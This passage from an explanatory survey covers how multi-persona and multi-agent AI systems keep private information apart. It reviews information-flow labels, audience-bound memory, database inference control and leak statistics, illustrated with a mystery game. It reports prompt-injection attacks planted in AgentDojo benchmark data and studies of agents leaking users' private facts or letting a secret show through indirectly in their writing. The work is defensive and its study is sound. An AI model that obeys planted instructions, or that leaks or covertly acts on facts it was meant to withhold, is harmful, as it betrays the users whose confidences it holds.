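The equation turns the earlier rule, that Ada should behave the same way whenever her own view is the same, into a test of the whole system. The test needs an exception for when Ben tells Ada what he saw, because her replies should depend on it from then on. Security researchers call such a deliberate exception declassification.

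Complete separation satisfies the requirement without relying on the model to withhold anything. In Du's formula, a reply depends on the incoming message, the retrieved memories and the current goals. If information told only to Ben affects none of the three, it cannot affect Ada's reply. In practice, Ben's facts tend to reach Ada's replies through a memory that somebody summarized together with his, or through goals set by a program that had read his notes.

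### Labels that follow the data

If Ada and Ben share many experiences, two separate memories duplicate a lot of material. A single store can avoid this by labelling each item with the personas that may use it. The rules for such labels go back to Dorothy Denning's 1976 lattice model. In a lattice, for any two labels there is a least strict label that keeps the restrictions of both, and data made from two items gets that label.

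*Securing AI Agents with Information-Flow Control* (Costa, Köpf and colleagues, 2025) describes a version in which each item's label is the set of people who may read it. When two items are combined, only people in both sets may read the result. For example, if the cook was in Ada's kitchen when the constable mentioned the hour, and Ben later told the cook what he saw, she is in both sets and may read a conclusion that combines the two facts.

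| Item | Personas that may use it |
|---|---|
| Ada's note that the safe was opened at nine | Ada, the cook |
| Ben's note that only Cleo was in the house at nine | Ben, the cook |
| A summary of both notes | The cook |

The program is allowed to give the cook the summary because she heard both facts. If she had heard neither, nobody would have heard both, and only the operator could use the summary.

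The label depends on the summary's sources, not its content. Ada could not use the summary even if it mentioned only the constable's visit on Monday, when she was there. The program should therefore keep the original notes as well as its record of the summary's sources.

*APPA* (2026) describes a system for AI agents that combines these sets of readers with the rule, mentioned earlier, that a summary is only as trustworthy as its least trusted source.

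### Why labels spread

In an ordinary program, one can often see that a result doesn't depend on a particular input. If the code adds two numbers and then prints a third, the third doesn't need the labels of the other two. One can't see this in a language model, because any word of its input might have influenced any word of its output. *Agent Security is a Systems Problem* (2026), a position paper from Google and several universities and companies, treats separating these influences as an open research challenge.

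The safe assumption is that whatever a model writes has the labels of everything it read. *Agent libOS* (2026), a design for running agents, keeps every label, even if the model appears not to have used that part of its input.

If a director, a model that decides what should happen next in the game, reads both Ada's and Ben's private notes, its output has a label with no personas on it. Even if that output is only "It looks like rain", no persona may say it. If the program saves the director's plan and supplies it again the next day, that day's output gets the same label. Security researchers call this label creep. In a conversation that keeps its history, the label can get stricter but never looser, so eventually the personas may say almost nothing.

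*The Limits of Information-Flow Control Enforcement for Agentic Systems* (Gregory, Domico and colleagues, 2026) simulated this process without a language model. The simulated agents carried out tasks of up to 20 steps, and some steps introduced sensitive data. An agent that had handled such data stayed marked as sensitive and passed the mark on with anything it sent. The paper measured lost usefulness as the share of steps that introduced sensitive data or were carried out by an agent already marked.

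The loss depended partly on the layout of the network. In tasks with four sensitive steps, it was about 5 percentage points higher when everything went through a central hub than when agents could contact each other directly, and about 3 points higher in a ring. The hub does worst because it picks up the mark from one agent and passes it to all the others, as a shared director would.

Dividing the work among more agents reduced the loss, because each agent's separate memory limits how far labels spread. This favours giving each persona its own context. But five agents have 10 direct links between them and twenty have 190, and a security program has to watch every link. Even the ideal network did not prevent the loss, so Gregory and colleagues conclude that a practical system also needs safe ways to remove labels. Their tasks were random graphs, so the percentages are weak evidence about any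 real game.

### Planning without reading the secrets

Costa and colleagues built a system called FIDES that lets a planning model work with data it hasn't read. When a tool returns data with a stricter label than the conversation's, FIDES stores the data and gives the planner only a variable name. The planner can then tell the program to send that variable's contents to someone. In the mystery game, a director could similarly have the program put Ada's third note into her input without learning what it says.

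Sometimes the planner needs information about the hidden data. A second model, which cannot use tools, then reads the data and answers a question about it. The answer also goes into a variable. If the program restricts the answer to yes or no, the planner can read it while getting very little information about the data.

The tests used AgentDojo, a set of simulated office, travel, banking and messaging tasks, with instructions planted in some of the data. 152 attacks succeeded against a basic planner with no label checks, and none succeeded with the checks once Costa and colleagues had discounted cases that the benchmark misjudged. The table shows how many ordinary tasks GPT-4o completed when there were no attacks.

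| Planner | Office | Travel | Banking | Messaging |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Basic, no label checks | 75.0% | 70.0% | 98.8% | 93.3% |
| Basic, with label checks | 37.0% | 73.0% | 37.5% | 20.0% |
| FIDES, with label checks | 59.0% | 41.0% | 52.5% | 47.6% |

The second row shows label creep in a working system. Once the basic planner had read one untrusted message, the checks blocked many of the actions it needed. FIDES made up for some of the lost task completions, except in the travel tasks, where the checks blocked little and GPT-4o had trouble using the variables. On average, its completion rate was about 8 percentage points higher than that of the basic planner with checks, and about 16 points higher with the reasoning model o1.

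In these tests, FIDES hid data because it might contain an attacker's instructions, never because it was confidential, so the results don't show how well the method would keep Ben's secrets from Ada. The tests also left out the restriction to yes-or-no answers.

FIDES also guarantees only explicit secrecy, which is weaker than noninterference. Explicit secrecy covers data that moves directly from one place to another, but not what an observer can infer from the system's choice of actions. Costa and colleagues consider full noninterference too restrictive because it would essentially forbid any publicly visible action after the system had read something secret. This gap is serious for personas. If the director reads Ben's note and then sends Ada to Cleo's room, none of Ben's words have been passed on, but Ada has acted on what Ben saw.

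*SPA* (2026) describes a stricter design that also labels decisions. If a plan says "if Ben saw Cleo, Ada searches her room", the search inherits the label of Ben's note, because whether it happens depends on the note. SPA also reduces one drawback of strictness by removing only the forbidden part of a final answer to the user, rather than rejecting the whole plan.

Another approach lets the model read everything and checks what it tries to send. *Confuse the Model, Control the Flow* (Shim, Karim and colleagues, 2026) describes a system that labels each private record with its owner and passes every outgoing message or edit through a program that the model cannot bypass. When a simple comparison isn't enough, a separate model that can't see the conversation compares the draft with the protected records. Across eight kinds of attack, between 0% and 3.3% of private items leaked. The assistant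 completed 72.4% of legitimate tasks, compared with 75.9% for the best alternative.

A similar check could compare Ada's drafts with Ben's notes, but it would work only if the second model recognized a paraphrase or an omission that revealed knowledge of the notes. The model writing as Ada would also have read the notes already, so they could still affect the drafts in ways the check missed.

### What happened when users shared a system

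The tested system most similar to an operator with many personas is an assistant that serves several people who should not all have the same information. Gupta, Mohammadi Sepahvand and colleagues (2026) wrote 265 workplace scenarios for such systems in *PiSAs*. In one kind of scenario, a team needs to schedule work, and the assistant should take into account that an employee is busy at ten without revealing that they have a medical appointment.

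Each user had an agent, and a coordinator passed messages between the agents. The test counts a visibility violation when a fact reaches the input or memory of an agent whose user should not have it. The violation rate for one scenario is the number of facts that leaked this way in any of three runs, divided by the number that the system should have hidden from at least one user. Putting such a fact in a store open to everyone counts as a violation even if nobody used it.

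Gupta and colleagues compared several kinds of memory using GPT-5.6 Sol, with strict instructions to protect privacy.

| Memory | Visibility violations | Needed facts gathered | Runs with any failure |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 11.0% | 58.9% | 85.9% |
| Private | 10.1% | 54.3% | 90.0% |
| Shared | 34.8% | 66.4% | 98.1% |
| Private and shared | 36.5% | 65.5% | 99.6% |

A run counted as a failure if it exposed even one fact wrongly or missed even one that the task needed.

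Adding a shared store to private memories more than tripled the violations. The shared store held 35.8% of the facts that someone should not have had, although agents had instructions to write there only what the whole team could see. On a smaller set of 36 scenarios, strict instructions reduced violations with the combined memory from 54.7% to 40.6%, but the share of needed facts that agents gathered also fell, from 93.2% to 63.2%.

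Giving each agent a private memory worked little better than giving it no saved memory. This makes sense because the agents without a saved memory were also separate, and each worked from its own user's documents and its own messages. The remaining violations came from agents telling each other things they shouldn't have.

The comparison with personas doesn't hold here, because if Ben tells Ada what he saw, she has learned it legitimately, even if he was foolish to tell her. Most of the 10.1% would therefore not be leaks in a mystery game. The shared store is more relevant, since Ada could find facts there that nobody had told her. But the 36.5% measures how many facts were exposed, and a persona with a forbidden fact in her input might still not use it.

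### One store with an audience for each memory

Keeping memories strictly separate causes omissions when people have experiences in common. Suppose Bob hears something in a group conversation and later talks to the assistant alone. If each conversation has its own memory, the assistant won't remember what they both heard.

Liu (2026), in *Authorization Before Context*, proposes recording who was present when the assistant learned each fact. These people are the fact's audience. The program adds a memory m to the model's input for a conversation C only if

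V(C) ⊆ Aud(m)

where V(C) is everyone who can currently see the conversation and Aud(m) is the memory's audience. Bob can thus hear about the group conversation when he is alone with the assistant, but not about something Alice said in private. If the program cannot tell who is present, it supplies only public facts.

The rule is simpler for personas because the model's input while it writes as Ada is for Ada alone. A memory may enter that input if she is in its audience. When Ben tells her what he saw, the program should create a new memory of that conversation with both of them in its audience. It should not add Ada to the audience of Ben's original memory, because she did not see the house herself.

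No forbidden fact entered the model's input in any of Liu's 79 invented scenarios, which follows from the rule as long as the program applies it correctly. But the rule can withhold too much. One memory store contained summaries that mixed several audiences without recording the source of each statement, so the program kept them from everyone except the assistant's owner. And if Alice and Bob learned the same fact separately, the assistant cannot mention it when both are present. Liu accepts this because working out what people know independently would require guesses about content, which could cause leaks.

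*Audience-Bound Persistent Memory* (Liu, 2026) later extended the rule to summaries and tested it on a larger scale, with 10,000 invented histories. A summary's audience included only the people who were in the audiences of all its sources. The two versions of the system assembled 200,000 inputs, and none contained a forbidden item. When the program searched one common memory by relevance alone, 82% of inputs contained at least one.

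Liu also measured how much of the permitted evidence appeared among the first five memories retrieved. The audience rule found 97.2% of it, compared with 74.0% for a separate memory per conversation and 67.4% for the unrestricted search. The unrestricted search did worst because memories about other people took up some of the five places. On one type of question, it found 97.4% of the evidence when there were no such memories and 61.6% when there were eight.

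So keeping other people's facts out of the search can prevent omissions as well as leaks. If Ada's memory is full of other suspects' remarks about nine o'clock, a search may miss what the constable told her. But Liu's histories were built to include competing facts about other participants, so separate memories would help less for personas whose lives hardly overlap.

Role-playing systems have begun to use similar rules. *Staying In Character* describes one called ReverieMem, which stores how a character experienced each scene, which facts are visible to it and how it speaks in different situations. The paper's 4,386 test questions require a character to answer what it could know and refuse what it could not, so a system cannot do well by always refusing. ReverieMem did better than all six systems the paper compared it with.

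*We Are What We Remember* (2026) limits each character to records that it can access and that predate the current turn, both when the program looks up memories and when it condenses them. The system also separates what a character observed from tentative interpretations, and the real user from the person the user is playing. This last distinction matters in a mystery, where a player may tell the program that they have played before but would not want Ada to mention it.

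### A planner that reads everything

Separate memories don't help if one program reads them all and then directs the personas. Game designers often want such a director to keep the story moving. It might tell Ada, "Ask the cook about Sunday." This seems harmless because it contains nothing from Ben's notes, but if the director would have sent her to the gardener had Ben seen someone else, the instruction depends on what Ben saw.

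An instruction chosen from k possibilities conveys at most log₂ k bits of information. A choice between two rooms conveys at most one bit, but that is enough to identify the culprit in a mystery with two suspects. Three such choices are enough for eight suspects. FIDES's yes-or-no answers therefore suit personas less well than they suit security, because a single yes or no is too short to contain an attacker's instructions but can still give away the solution to a mystery.

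The director can avoid the problem by using only Ada's memory to set her goals. It can also decide some events in advance, such as the constable arriving at ten no matter who is guilty. But it cannot safely read Ben's notes and then decide what Ada should find interesting.

Information can also leak through the order in which personas speak. If Ada gets a turn whenever Ben's notes mention her, the player could learn something about those notes from how often she interrupts. A shared search index can leak information too, on a smaller scale. Liu points out that forbidden text still contributes to the statistics that rank permitted memories, even though it never enters the model's input. If Ben hears the word "safe" a hundred times, it becomes common in the index and may count for less when the program searches Ada's memories. Strict noninterference would therefore require separate index statistics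 too, although for most games this effect is too small to matter.

### When the access data are wrong

A separate memory, like a persona view, is only as good as the access data used to select its contents. Liu's guarantee offers no protection unless the program has correctly identified everyone present. In doubtful cases, supplying only public facts avoids a possible leak but may leave out something the persona should know.

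Some cases have no clear answer even when the program has a reliable log of who was where. When Gupta and colleagues had people check which users should have access to which facts, the checkers agreed with the benchmark's labels 80.6% of the time. The checkers were judging workplace roles, which are vaguer than who was in a kitchen, but an operator faces the same vagueness when it decides what a colleague or a neighbour would normally be told.

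Separate memories cause a different kind of error when two personas should share a fact. Suppose Ada and Ben had dinner together on Saturday, and the program wrote a separate summary of the evening for each of them. Ada's summary says they discussed Cleo's debts, while Ben's says only that they ate trout. If the player asks Ben about the debts, he will deny that the subject came up, and the player will reasonably conclude that one of them is lying. Real people also remember evenings differently, but this difference would be an accident of summarizing. The program could check both accounts against a common record of the dinner that both personas can read.

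### What the personas can no longer do together

Keeping information apart also makes it harder to use. Gupta and colleagues measured how often systems without a saved memory reached the correct decision in each scenario. With GPT-5.6 Sol, a single agent with all the information was right 73.7% of the time. Separate agents were right 45.9% of the time when they had to go through a coordinator and 59.3% when they could contact each other directly. With Claude Fable 5.1, the single agent was right 83.3% of the time, and separate agents were right about 71% of the time in both arrangements.

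Some of this loss comes from caution, because the instructions told agents to share the absolute minimum. In the smaller set of scenarios, agents with a coordinator gathered 87.5% of the needed facts without any privacy instruction and 55.4% with the strict one. The rest of the loss comes from having to ask. An agent that doesn't have a fact must realize that someone else might have it, then ask the right person a question that brings it out.

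Personas with separate memories can't combine what they know unless they talk to each other. This may be no loss in a mystery game, where the player is supposed to put the clues together. It matters more when the personas have a job to do, such as planning a festival in a simulated town. Their operator could solve the problem immediately from its own records, but the townspeople have to meet, and one of them has to remember to mention that the hall is already booked.

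## What goes wrong when a conclusion draws on several personas' knowledge?

The townspeople planning a festival lose something because nobody combines what they know, whereas in the mystery game the operator may combine facts that the characters should know only separately. Ada knows only the hour of the theft, and Ben knows only who was in the house at nine. A model that reads both their records can name the culprit, and that conclusion may then affect what Ada says and does. A program that compares her replies with Ben's notes could easily miss this, because "Cleo opened the safe" isn't in his notes either.

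### How the conclusion gets out

The most obvious leak is for Ada to tell the player that Cleo opened the safe.

A question can also leak the conclusion. If Ada asks Cleo whether the lock gave her any trouble, Ada must already suspect her. Ada could ask everyone where they were at nine, since anybody who knew the hour might ask that. To tell these questions apart, the operator has to consider what a person would need to believe before asking them.

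Ada can also act on the conclusion without stating it. For example, she might move her jewellery out of Cleo's reach but leave it where the gardener could take it. She would then be treating Cleo as guilty, though nothing she has learned distinguishes between the two suspects.

An assistant can also convey a conclusion indirectly. KC, Neekhra and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond Disclosure*, imagine a cancer survivor who has a legal right not to tell insurers about the illness. The survivor tells a chatbot they fear the cancer will return, and later asks it for help with an insurance form. The chatbot's draft never mentions cancer, but it mentions regular hospital follow-ups and a career break for health reasons, and the insurer's software rates the applicant as a higher risk.

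A secret can shape what a model writes even when the model never states it. In *Can You Keep a Secret?*, Holtzman and West (2026) gave models a secret word, such as "violin", told them not to mention it or hint at it, and asked for a short story. The same model then read two stories written with different secret words and picked the one it thought was written with a given word. No story contained its secret word, but Llama 4 Maverick chose correctly 79% of the time and Claude Opus 4.6 78%, compared with 50% for guessing. Given 20 tries per story to name the secret word, Opus succeeded for 14 of 30 stories.

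When a stricter instruction told the models to avoid any theme or image associated with the secret word, they wrote about contrasting themes instead. When the word was "patience", Opus wrote about a man who throws a plate at the wall and drives off at ninety miles an hour. Its accuracy in choosing between stories fell to 25%, which is as informative as 75%, because reversing its choices would give the right answer three times out of four.

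The effect disappeared in short jokes, partly because several models told the same joke whatever the secret was. Ada's answers to direct questions may be similarly constrained. But her choice of whom to visit next is open, more like choosing the subject of a story. If her input contains the solution and an instruction to keep it quiet, she may keep returning to Cleo or carefully avoid her. Either way, she would have behaved differently if the gardener had been guilty.

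### When may a persona use a conclusion?

A system that carefully tracks what each persona knows would need a rule like this: a persona may use a conclusion in its statements, questions or actions only if it holds a full support set for that conclusion and would plausibly have drawn the inference. Ada, for example, meets the first condition only once Ben has told her what he saw and she believes him.

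A persona view mostly enforces the first condition, but the operator still has to check that condition when something else has influenced the persona, such as a planner that has read everyone's notes.

This check can be hard. In propositional logic, every basic statement is either true or false, and "and", "or" and "not" combine them into longer ones. A conclusion follows from a set of facts if it is true in every case where all the facts are true. With n basic statements there are 2ⁿ cases, so 20 statements give 1,048,576 cases.

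One case where the facts are true and the conclusion is false proves that the conclusion does not follow, and such a case is quick to verify. There may be no equally short proof that a conclusion does follow. Deciding whether a conclusion follows is coNP-complete, which means that it is at least as hard as every other problem whose "no" answers have short proofs. No known method always gives the answer in polynomial time, meaning time bounded by a fixed power of the length of the input. Even so, the check may not need exponential time in the worst case, and typical checks may be quicker.

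This check is easy in many cases in a game. If every rule has the form "if these facts hold, so does that one", a program can start from what Ada knows and add consequences until nothing new appears. The time this takes grows only in proportion to the total length of the facts and rules. The rule that leads from the hour and the sighting to Cleo has this form. A fact like "it was either Cleo or the gardener" does not, and many such alternatives can make the check much harder.

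Listing all the minimal support sets can also be impractical. Suppose the case against Cleo depends on ten points, with two witnesses for each. One witness per point is enough, so the 20 pieces of testimony give 2¹⁰ = 1,024 minimal support sets. If any ten of the 20 pieces were enough, there would be 184,756. But the operator doesn't need the list to check Ada. With two witnesses per point, it only has to see whether she has heard at least one of them on each point.

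Logic also covers only the rules that someone has written down. *Authorization Propagation in Multi-Agent AI Systems* (2026) describes the combining step as a function that turns several pieces of data, each of which a user is allowed to see, into a result that the user perhaps should not see. In an AI agent, that function is a neural network whose behaviour nobody has formally specified. The paper calls the problem unsolved in the general case. For example, a model may draw a conclusion from Cleo's wet shoes that no rule in the game covers.

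The second condition, that the persona would plausibly have drawn the inference, requires judging the persona's attention and skill. Suppose Ada has been puzzling over the theft since Monday. When Ben says on Tuesday that only Cleo was in the house at nine, Ada will probably see at once what it means. But if she hardly cared about the theft, and Ben mentioned it during a long complaint about the trains, she might never connect the two facts. The player could prompt her to connect them by asking who was in the house when the safe was opened.

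The operator can make an inattentive Ada name Cleo immediately, or leave an attentive Ada with no idea who did it even though she has both facts. Settling each persona's abilities before the game starts can partly prevent these errors. For example, Ada might connect two facts about the same event if she learned both within a week, but never follow an argument of more than three steps. Such rules are crude, but they prevent the operator from making her cleverer whenever the reasoning leads to Cleo.

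### How databases keep people from combining facts

Database researchers have worked for decades on a similar problem, called the inference problem, in which someone combines answers they are allowed to have and works out one they are not. For example, if a household publishes the total wages of its staff and the total without the gardener, anyone can subtract to find the gardener's wage. *The Inference Problem* (Farkas and Jajodia, 2002) surveys methods for preventing this, which are known as inference control.

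One way to keep facts apart is to base what someone may read on what they have already read. *The Chinese Wall Security Policy* (Brewer and Nash, 1989) formalized a rule of this kind for financial analysts, who must not advise a company if they have inside knowledge of a competitor. The rule puts competing companies in the same class and lets an analyst read the files of only one company in each class, so the computer has to record what each analyst has read. A new analyst can start with any oil company, but once she has read its files, she can't read those of its rivals, though she can still read a bank's.

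In the mystery game, Ada's and Ben's records could be put in the same class. A planner that had read about the hour could not then read about the sighting, so it could not combine them. Brewer and Nash apply the restriction to the person rather than to each program the person runs, because otherwise an analyst could read two rivals' files through two programs. An operator could create the same loophole by giving Ada's record to one model and Ben's to another, then letting both save notes in a shared file.

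Information can also pass through a third party. Suppose one analyst may read the files of Oil Company A and a bank, while another may read those of Oil Company B and the same bank. If the first analyst copies Company A's data into the bank's files, the second can read a competitor's secrets. Brewer and Nash therefore also bar an analyst who can read one company's confidential information from writing to another company's files.

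The wall is stricter than a support set requires. If a conclusion needs five facts from five personas, a planner could read any four and still be unable to derive the conclusion from them, but the wall would let it read only one. Brewer and Nash also say that they don't address inference. Their rule prevents someone from reading two rivals' files, but not from guessing one company's plans from public information.

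Controlled query evaluation deals with inference directly. In the version that Biskup and Weibert describe in *Confidentiality Policies for Controlled Query Evaluation*, the system logs every answer it has given a user, along with what the user knew beforehand. Before it gives a new answer, a program called a censor checks whether that answer would complete the derivation of a secret. Answer v to question i is unsafe if, for some secret Ψ:

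log before question i, together with v ⊨ Ψ

The symbol ⊨ means that the statements on the left entail the one on the right.

Suppose the game's author does not want Ada to identify the culprit before the last act, and Ada asks Ben who was in the house at nine. Her log already contains the hour of the theft, so the answer "only Cleo" would let her work out that Cleo did it. If she didn't know the hour, the same answer wouldn't tell her who the culprit was.

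Ben now has to refuse or lie, and both have drawbacks. Suppose Ada knows the culprit is either Cleo or the gardener, and the author wants to keep her from accusing either. If she asks Ben whether it was Cleo and he says no, she will accuse the gardener. If he also says it wasn't the gardener, she will know he has lied. A system that relies only on lies therefore also has to keep people from learning that at least one of several secrets is true. Refusing avoids the contradiction, but it can mean withholding harmless answers.

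Biskup and Weibert combine the two methods. Their system can answer "yes", "no" or "I don't know", and if the true answer is unsafe, it gives a safe one instead. It refuses only if all three would reveal something. They prove that for every secret, another possible database in which the secret is not true would have produced exactly the same answers, so the user cannot be sure that the secret is true.

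Sometimes a person has to hide that they know something at all. In one of Biskup and Weibert's examples, Jim is supposed to be doing housework but secretly goes to watch his football team. Afterwards he must not let his wife see that he knows the result. Cleo has the same problem with the hour of the theft, because saying "I won't tell you when it happened" would reveal that she knows it.

Ada is in a simpler position because she can truthfully say "I don't know who did it", so she needs neither to lie nor to refuse. But if the model has her say "I can't tell you who did it", the answer implies that she knows, which leaks the operator's conclusion even though she hasn't named anyone.

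More recent work by Bonatti, Cima and colleagues (2025), *Enhancing cooperativity in controlled query evaluation over ontologies*, tries to make these systems more helpful. Their system bases each decision on the questions a user has asked, and answers honestly for as long as it can before it resorts to deception. It treats several users as a single user who asks all of their questions. The same precaution makes sense if two players might share what they learn, because separate logs would miss what they could work out together. Checking a yes-or-no question can also be quick when the facts and rules are in a suitably restricted language, because the system can turn the question into an ordinary database query. Questions that ask for a list of answers are harder in general.

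These methods do not transfer easily to language models. *Authorization Architectures for Tool-Using AI Agents* (2026) points out that the classic research assumes a fixed database and statistical questions, whereas an agent collects changing material from many sources and combines it by reasoning in ordinary language. An operator can keep a similar log, but still needs a way to decide what can be inferred from a conversation.

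### A refusal can reveal the secret

A censor that consults a secret before deciding whether to refuse can reveal the secret. *Query Auditing*, a university lecture by Shmatikov, explains this with an example from the computer scientist Kobbi Nissim. A database holds three numbers, and users may learn totals but never an individual number. A user asks for the sum and is told it is 15. The user then asks for the largest number, and the system refuses.

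A user who knows that three numbers add up to 15 asks for the largest, and the system refuses to answer. The system refuses only when an answer would reveal an individual number. The largest must be at least 5, and if it were more than 5, revealing it would not settle what any particular number was, so the system would have answered. The user can therefore infer that the largest is exactly 5, which means all three are 5.

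In 2005, Kenthapadi, Mishra and Nissim proposed a solution called simulatable auditing, in which the system decides whether to refuse based only on the questions and the answers it has already given. The user has the same information and could have predicted the refusal, so the refusal reveals nothing new about the data. The drawback is that the system refuses more often. In Nissim's example, it would have to refuse to give the largest number whatever the three numbers were, because the answer could be 5.

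The same problem could arise in the mystery game. Suppose a program blocks any draft in which Ada names the real culprit, and has her say "I'd rather not talk about that" instead. When the player asks about each suspect in turn, Ada speculates about the gardener but won't talk about Cleo. The player can now tell that Cleo is the culprit, even though the blocked drafts may have contained only guesses. A simulatable version would not consult the solution, so it would let Ada speculate about both suspects or about neither.

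### When someone else combines the answers

A player who hears about the hour from Ada and the sighting from Ben is supposed to combine what they said. In other settings, such as when an assistant has access to several people's confidential records, the operator may have to prevent this kind of combination.

Checking each answer separately will not always work. In the version of the mystery with the gardener, the hour and the sighting settle the question only together. If the four possible worlds are equally likely, either fact alone leaves the two suspects equally likely to be guilty. Information theorists measure how much one thing reveals about another as mutual information, written I and measured in bits:

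I(culprit; hour) = 0
I(culprit; sighting) = 0
I(culprit; hour and sighting) = 1

A program that measured what each reply revealed about the culprit would therefore approve both. *Information-Theoretic Privacy Control for Sequential Multi-Agent LLM Systems* (2026) gives a related result for agents that pass their work along a chain. Even if each agent's output reveals only a limited amount about its own private data, the system as a whole can reveal much more. *Agents That Know Too Much* (2026), a survey of privacy in AI agents, uses the term "composition" for disclosures that appear only when someone combines two or more responses. According to the survey, checks on individual steps address this kind of leak least.

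In *The Sum Leaks More Than Its Parts*, Patil, Stengel-Eskin and Bansal (2025) tested whether models could prevent someone from inferring private information by combining several agents' answers. They gave each agent a table that was harmless by itself. In their main example, one agent can look up customers' names, another their purchases, and a third their insurance claims. Someone who questions all three can work out that John, who has no diagnosed heart condition, is monitoring himself for heart trouble.

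The test had 119 scenarios, some with sensitive conclusions and some with harmless ones. Qwen3-32B played the questioner and received a correct plan of questions, so the results show how much the agents would reveal to someone who already knew what to ask. Patil and colleagues compared several defences. With plain reasoning, each agent reasoned step by step about its own data. In another defence, agents also had a list of sensitive combinations and the earlier questions, and estimated what the questioner knew and intended. In a third, the agents pooled their histories of questions and answers and voted, and a single vote was enough to block.

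| Defence | Qwen3-32B | Gemini 2.5 Pro | GPT-5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Plain reasoning | 31.1% / 68.9% | 34.1% / 65.9% | 70.5% / 63.6% |
| Estimating the questioner's knowledge | 88.8% / 57.1% | 96.6% / 52.9% | 94.2% / 61.6% |
| Pooled histories and a vote | 86.5% / 70.2% | 89.9% / 69.7% | 88.0% / 66.3% |

The first figure in each cell is the share of sensitive scenarios where the questioner failed to reach the conclusion, and the second is the share of harmless scenarios where it succeeded.

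With plain reasoning, Qwen3-32B stopped the questioner in 31.1% of sensitive scenarios, but the questioner also failed in 31.1% of harmless ones. For Gemini, both failure rates were 34.1%. Neither agent showed any sign of treating sensitive questions differently from harmless ones, and some of the apparent protection may have come from the questioner's own mistakes. GPT-5 did treat the two kinds of question differently.

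A log of earlier questions helped only a model that could use it. Adding the log to the list of sensitive combinations raised GPT-5's blocking rate from 75.9% to 92.1%, but Qwen3-32B's fell from 35.8% to 29.8%. A database censor is certain to check every question against its log, but a language model may have the same log in its input and not recognize that its next answer would complete a sensitive combination.

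Some of the benefit of voting may come from having several chances to block. When a single Qwen3-32B agent voted several times and any one vote was enough to block, it stopped 97.1% of sensitive inferences. But it also blocked too often, so only 57.4% of harmless inferences succeeded. Patil and colleagues also paired each sensitive scenario with a harmless one and counted how often the agents handled both correctly. The best result was 61.8%, for Gemini with pooled histories.

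*PrivAct* (2026) later used the same scenarios to test agents trained to protect privacy. With Llama-3.1-8B defending against Qwen3-32B, the trained agents consistently handled more pairs correctly than agents using plain reasoning. Plain reasoning is a weak baseline, though, because it worked poorly for two of the three models in the original test.

In Patil's experiments, each agent has one piece of information and someone outside tries to combine the pieces, whereas Ada's operator has already combined her facts with Ben's and has to keep the result from affecting what Ada does. An agent that is good at refusing suspicious questions might still act on that result and search Cleo's room.

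### Inventing an innocent route afterwards

Suppose Ada accuses Cleo on Monday evening, before Ben has told her anything. The game's author notices and looks for an explanation. Perhaps the cook saw everyone except Cleo leave the house before nine and told Ada that afternoon. Nothing in the record contradicts this, and it gives Ada a full support set.

But the author looked for this route only because Ada had reached the right answer. People who know how something turned out tend to overestimate how predictable it was, which psychologists call hindsight bias. Working backwards from the accusation, the author sees the one sequence of events that leads to it, and is less likely to think of the afternoons when the cook was in the cellar, or saw who left but never mentioned it.

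Suppose there was a 30% chance that the cook was watching the door, a 50% chance that she would then notice who had stayed behind, a 40% chance that she would tell Ada, and a 60% chance that Ada would connect this with the hour. No step is surprising, but the chance of all four is 3.6%. An author who judges each step separately may not notice how unlikely the whole sequence is.

The author also shouldn't reject the accusation just because this route is unlikely. If there were 20 independent routes, each as likely as this one, Ada would have about a 52% chance of learning enough through at least one. The author therefore needs to estimate how likely she was to reach the conclusion by any route, starting from what she knew on Monday morning. That estimate should include false rumours, since some would have led her to accuse the gardener.

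One way to estimate this is to rerun the day many times from Monday morning. A program that knows where everyone was can decide what the cook sees, but the model writing as Ada should receive only what reaches her. If she accuses Cleo in three runs out of a hundred, the accusation was unlikely, even if the story sounds natural in those three.

Asking a model that knows the solution is a poor way to find out whether Ada could have worked it out. In forecasting experiments by Li and colleagues, later events could influence models' predictions even when the reasons the models gave never mentioned those events. Likewise, a model that knows Cleo is guilty may write a convincing account of how Ada worked it out, whether or not she would have.

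Inventing a way for Ada to learn a fact also changes what other people know. If the cook saw that only Cleo stayed behind, that fact belongs in the cook's record as well as Ada's. If the cook was also in the kitchen on Monday morning when the constable told Ada the hour, she has known both facts for as long as anyone, and the author has to explain why she didn't accuse Cleo.

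## Do errors become certain as personas and messages multiply?

A game's author can rerun Ada's day a hundred times to check one suspicious accusation, but nobody can do that for every message when thousands of personas are talking at once. So it matters how quickly rare mistakes add up.

### The chance of at least one leak

An opportunity is one occasion on which a leak could occur, such as one message that the model writes as Ada with Ben's sighting in its input. Suppose every opportunity has the same chance p of a leak, regardless of what happens at the others. The chance of no leak is 1 − p at one opportunity and (1 − p)ⁿ over n of them, so the chance of at least one leak is:

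1 − (1 − p)ⁿ

The dating network that Anthropic found produced roughly 2.36 million messages in two weeks. The table shows what the formula gives if every message was an opportunity for a leak. The leak rates are illustrative because nobody has published a measured rate for the network.

| Chance of a leak per message | Expected number of leaks | Chance of at least one leak |
|---|---|---|
| One in 100,000 | 23.6 | Almost 100% |
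| One in a million | 2.36 | 91% |
| One in ten million | 0.24 | 21% |
| Four in a billion | 0.01 | Just under 1% |

If one message in a million leaked something, the operator would very probably have leaked something to somebody. But a user with the average 94 messages would have had about a one in 10,600 chance of receiving a leak.

Operators would also find it hard to show that a leak rate is low enough. If an operator tests m messages and finds no leak, it can be 95% confident only that the rate is below about 3/m, because a higher rate would have produced at least one leak more than 95% of the time. To show that the rate is below four in a billion, the operator would need about 750 million leak-free test messages, more than 300 times as many messages as the network produced.

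The formula assumes that leaks are independent, but they can come in bursts. If a bad summary puts Ben's sighting in Ada's memory, she may repeat it to everyone who asks. Suppose leaks always come ten at a time but still average one per million messages. The expected number of bursts would then be 0.236, compared with 2.36 separate leaks, and the chance of any leak would fall from 91% to 21%.

### How many facts does each persona have to leave out?

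If each of N personas has k private facts, each persona must hold back the (N − 1)k facts that belong to the others, which makes N(N − 1)k restrictions in all. With ten facts each, three personas have 60 restrictions and 4,700 have about 221 million. Doubling the number of personas roughly quadruples the total. With 4,700 personas, there are also about 1.1 billion pairs of facts from different personas. Most of these pairs would support no new conclusion, but some might support one that neither persona could reach alone, as the hour and the sighting do.

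These totals greatly overstate the danger if each persona has a separate input, because the model can't repeat facts that it doesn't have. What matters then is the number of foreign facts in view, meaning other personas' private facts that are in the input when the model writes a message. If there are f of them on average, and each has a small chance q of slipping out, the expected number of leaks in n messages is:

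n × f × q

The number of personas doesn't appear in this formula. We would expect no leaks of this kind in a network of 4,700 personas with clean inputs, while in a game with three personas and one shared transcript, each persona would have 20 foreign facts in view every time it spoke. But f can grow with N if the personas share a store, or if a director that has read everyone's notes sets their goals.

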